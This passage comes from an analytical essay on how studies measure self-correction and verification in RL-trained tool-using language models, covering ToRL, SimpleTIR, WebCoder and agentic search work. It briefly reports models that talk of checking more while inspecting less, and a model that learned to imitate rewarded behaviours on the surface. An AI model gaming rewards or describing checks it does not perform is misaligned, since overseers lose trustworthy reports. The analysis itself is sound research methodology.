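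One example cannot show how often the model repaired its code or whether RL taught it to. Feng and colleagues say that the fine-tuning data contained no explicit training in code self-correction, but none of their metrics counts corrections before or after RL. They do report that the share of responses containing code rose to nearly 98%, and that in correct responses the last piece of code almost always ran without an error. That second figure doesn't distinguish code that worked the first time from code the model repaired. The share of failed calls followed by a changed call that worked would be more useful, and the logs could have provided it.

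A language model also classified the purpose of each piece of code from its context. Calculation and verification were the most common purposes. These labels are the model's judgements, and code intended as a check may still test very little.

ToRL applies RL directly to Qwen2.5-Math base models, so fine-tuning on tool-use traces cannot explain what the models learned. Li, Zou and Liu also rely on chosen examples as evidence of self-correction. In one, the model fixes its code after a type error. In the other, the model has to identify three of twelve numbered balls. It first derives 2, 10 and 13, although no ball has the number 13. It then writes a program "to verify the solution", gets 3, 10 and 12, and changes its answer. This second example meets all four conditions for verification, and the contradiction came from a returned value instead of an error message.

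The default training setup allowed one call per response, so a model that got an error could not run a corrected version. The type-error example contains two executions, so it presumably comes from a run with a higher limit. Corrections across calls may be uncommon even without a strict limit. In *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025), another study of zero-RL with Python, most successful solutions that used the tool ran code only once.

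ToRL's execution records show more responses with code and a larger share of code running without errors. Neither measures correction, and the second can rise if a model writes simpler code. The paper measures effective code partly by the share of code that the model writes before its final answer. Code that only verifies an answer already given lowers this share, so a model that stopped checking its finished answers would seem to write more effective code.

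### Judges that count corrections

Besides showing chosen examples, *SimpleTIR* (2025) uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to count reasoning patterns in whole responses. The paper illustrates the patterns as sequences of code and results, so its error-correction category is close to an event rule, although Claude applies it. The zero-RL model SimpleTIR-32B corrected an error in 38.0% of responses, compared with 25.8% for Feng and colleagues' model. Cross-verification appeared in 86.0% of SimpleTIR-32B's responses and 82.4% of the other model's.

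These percentages cover only responses with correct final answers, which leaves out many of the corrections that failed. A model that makes more coding errors also has more opportunities to correct them. The comparison has no figure for the base model, so it cannot show that either behaviour emerged during RL. *SimpleTIR* argues only that zero-RL reinforces patterns from pretraining.

*ToolSelf* (2026) compares a model before and after training, but its two training stages include preference optimisation, whereas the other studies use outcome RL. An LLM judge found self-correction in 40.0% of Qwen3-8B's runs before training and 49.1% afterwards, while verification rose from 70.3% to 84.8%. The paper calls these abilities emergent. However, the judge read the sub-goals the agent had set for each stage, joined into one text. A sub-goal such as "verify the date" shows that the agent planned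 a check, but confirming that it made one would require examining its tool calls.

### More talk of checking, less inspection

In *WebCoder* (October 2026), Dou, Yang and colleagues compared word counts with execution records during RL. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to build web pages, with a tool that displays the finished page. Early in training, the reward fell and then partly recovered, and they examined traces from before, during and after the dip. The table covers tasks in which the model had to reproduce a page from a screenshot.

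| | Steps 1–4 | Steps 8–11 (dip) | Steps 12–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "check" per 10,000 words | 60.1 | 85.3 | 84.3 |
| "look" per 10,000 words | 63.2 | 125.3 | 89.1 |
| Traces that used the display tool | 79.8% | 66.9% | 78.7% |
| Calls that repeated an earlier one | 0.24% | 2.45% | 0.86% |

During the dip, the word "check" became about 40% more common, while the display tool appeared in fewer traces. After the dip, use of the tool returned almost to its starting level, but "check" stayed at its new rate. Anyone tracking only the word would have concluded that the model was inspecting its work more. Dou and colleagues conclude that researchers need operation records to tell whether such language leads to action.

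The count of display-tool calls misses some inspection, because the model could also crop and read the original screenshot. The word "reference" also became more common during the dip, so some of the extra talk may have accompanied that kind of inspection. The comparison also uses totals for each period, so it does not show whether a particular "check" preceded a call. No published study seems to label the same segments both from the text and from the events, although one may exist.

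One trace from the dip shows why a call alone is not enough. The model cropped the screenshot, read the resulting file twice, then cropped a larger area and read that file twice. All four reads returned a notice that the system had omitted the image. The model saw nothing, so none of these inspection calls meets the condition of a usable result.

### Whether tool use corrects failures

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, measured the effect of a tool on the outcome. They tested two vision-language models at 21 points during RL, with and without a tool for zooming in on part of an image. The difference in accuracy is

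*G = call gain + no-call gain − call harm − no-call harm*.

Call gain is the share of problems that the model fails without the tool but solves after calling it. Call harm is the share that it solves without the tool but gets wrong after calling it. The no-call terms cover answers that change when the tool is available but the model does not use it.

Suppose a model's calls rescue 6 of 100 problems and spoil 5, and the no-call terms are zero. The tool then adds 1 percentage point to accuracy. If RL reduces the spoiled problems to 1, the tool adds 5 percentage points, even though it still rescues only 6 problems.

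Ma and colleagues similarly found that most of the improvement during RL also appeared without the tool. RL made the tool less harmful, but made limited progress in teaching the model to correct failures with it. This is much stronger evidence about correction than a hand-picked example, because it rests on call records and paired runs. However, it covers only one visual tool, and "correction" here means a difference between two separate runs, so the model need not have written a wrong answer and then revised it.

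### Behaviours induced from search traces

In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) induced categories from the traces of models that answer questions by searching the web. They chose 500 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly and Qwen3-1.7B did not. Given both models' traces for each question, a language model explained why Gemini's succeeded, extracted the behaviours responsible, and merged similar ones across questions. This left four behaviours: information verification, authority evaluation (judging which sources to trust), adaptive search and error recovery.

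Every successful trace came from Gemini and every failed one from Qwen, so the method could identify Gemini's habits as well as the causes of success. Chen and colleagues' comparisons of two models have the same problem.

An LLM judge reads each whole trace, including the search results, and answers yes or no for each category. It could in principle count a behaviour only when the corresponding event occurs in the trace, but its instructions are looser. A trace can count as information verification if the model explicitly bases a conclusion on what it found, even if it never tests an earlier claim. It can count as error recovery if the model acknowledges that a search has failed.

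| Qwen3-1.7B | Before RL | After outcome RL | After RL that also rewarded the behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information verification | 28.3% | 25.2% | 67.3% |
| Authority evaluation | 18.1% | 9.8% | 50.8% |
| Error recovery | 39.7% | 11.2% | 86.5% |
| Score on GAIA (assistant tasks) | 3.9% | 16.3% | 7.8% |

Outcome RL raised the GAIA score while these behaviours became less common, which contradicts the idea that outcome RL generally makes them emerge. (Another table in the paper gives 11.7% for the score after outcome RL.) But error recovery may have fallen partly because the model made fewer errors, since it learned to write its actions in the required format within the first 20 steps of RL. For example, suppose that before training 50 of 100 traces contain a failure and the model recovers in 30 of them, while after training 10 contain a failure and it recovers in 8. The share of all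 traces with a recovery falls from 30% to 8%, even though the model now recovers in 80% of the traces with a failure, up from 60%.

For the results in the last column, Jin and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward for each behaviour that a trace displayed. The behaviours became far more common, but GAIA performance was worse than with outcome RL alone. They conclude that the model learned to imitate the surface of the behaviours. This is plausible, and would mean that a judge can mistake imitation for the real behaviour even when it sees the calls. Alternatively, the model might have made real checks that used up its limited steps. Counting those checks in the logs would help distinguish the two explanations.

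Fine-tuning on traces with all four behaviours before RL gave an average score of 22.3 on three web benchmarks, compared with 13.9 for RL alone and 20.0 after fine-tuning on traces chosen for correct answers. Traces with the behaviours worked equally well whether their answers were right or wrong. But the traces with all four behaviours averaged 6.8 steps, compared with 3.9 for those chosen for correct answers, so the model may have benefited from learning to search for longer as well as from the behaviours themselves.

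The paper's case study does not resolve this. Its question is about enrolment in a clinical trial on acne, but the sentence labelled information verification is about checking a quotation in an article, and the one labelled authority evaluation is about aquatic species. Both sentences also appear elsewhere in the paper as general examples, so they may have entered the case study by mistake. The searches are more informative. The model finds the trial's identification number, uses it in three differently worded searches and answers 90. It adapts its searches to what it has found, but it never states the figure before answering, so no call verifies it.

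### What an event rule misses

An executed test can be too weak to expose an error. In the car park example, a stay of 120 minutes costs 4 euros whether the function rounds up or down, so testing it on 120 minutes would not have revealed the rounding error. Software engineers measure the strength of tests by planting small errors in a program and counting how many the tests catch. The same method could grade the checks in a trace.

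Repeated calls are also ambiguous. Dou and colleagues count a call as redundant if it repeats the same tool and arguments with no modification in between, which separates repetition from a new attempt. But a changed call can be a blind guess. A model that changes one line after another until an error disappears will satisfy a rule for backtracking without having found the cause. Repeating a call unchanged can also be sensible, for example if a website was temporarily unavailable.

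Some revisions don't show up in the calls or their results. A model may correct a mistaken formula in prose before running any code, or fix its answer in prose after a call returns a correct result for the wrong question. When no call fails before the correction and no call changes after it, an event rule would miss it, so researchers still need someone to read the text.
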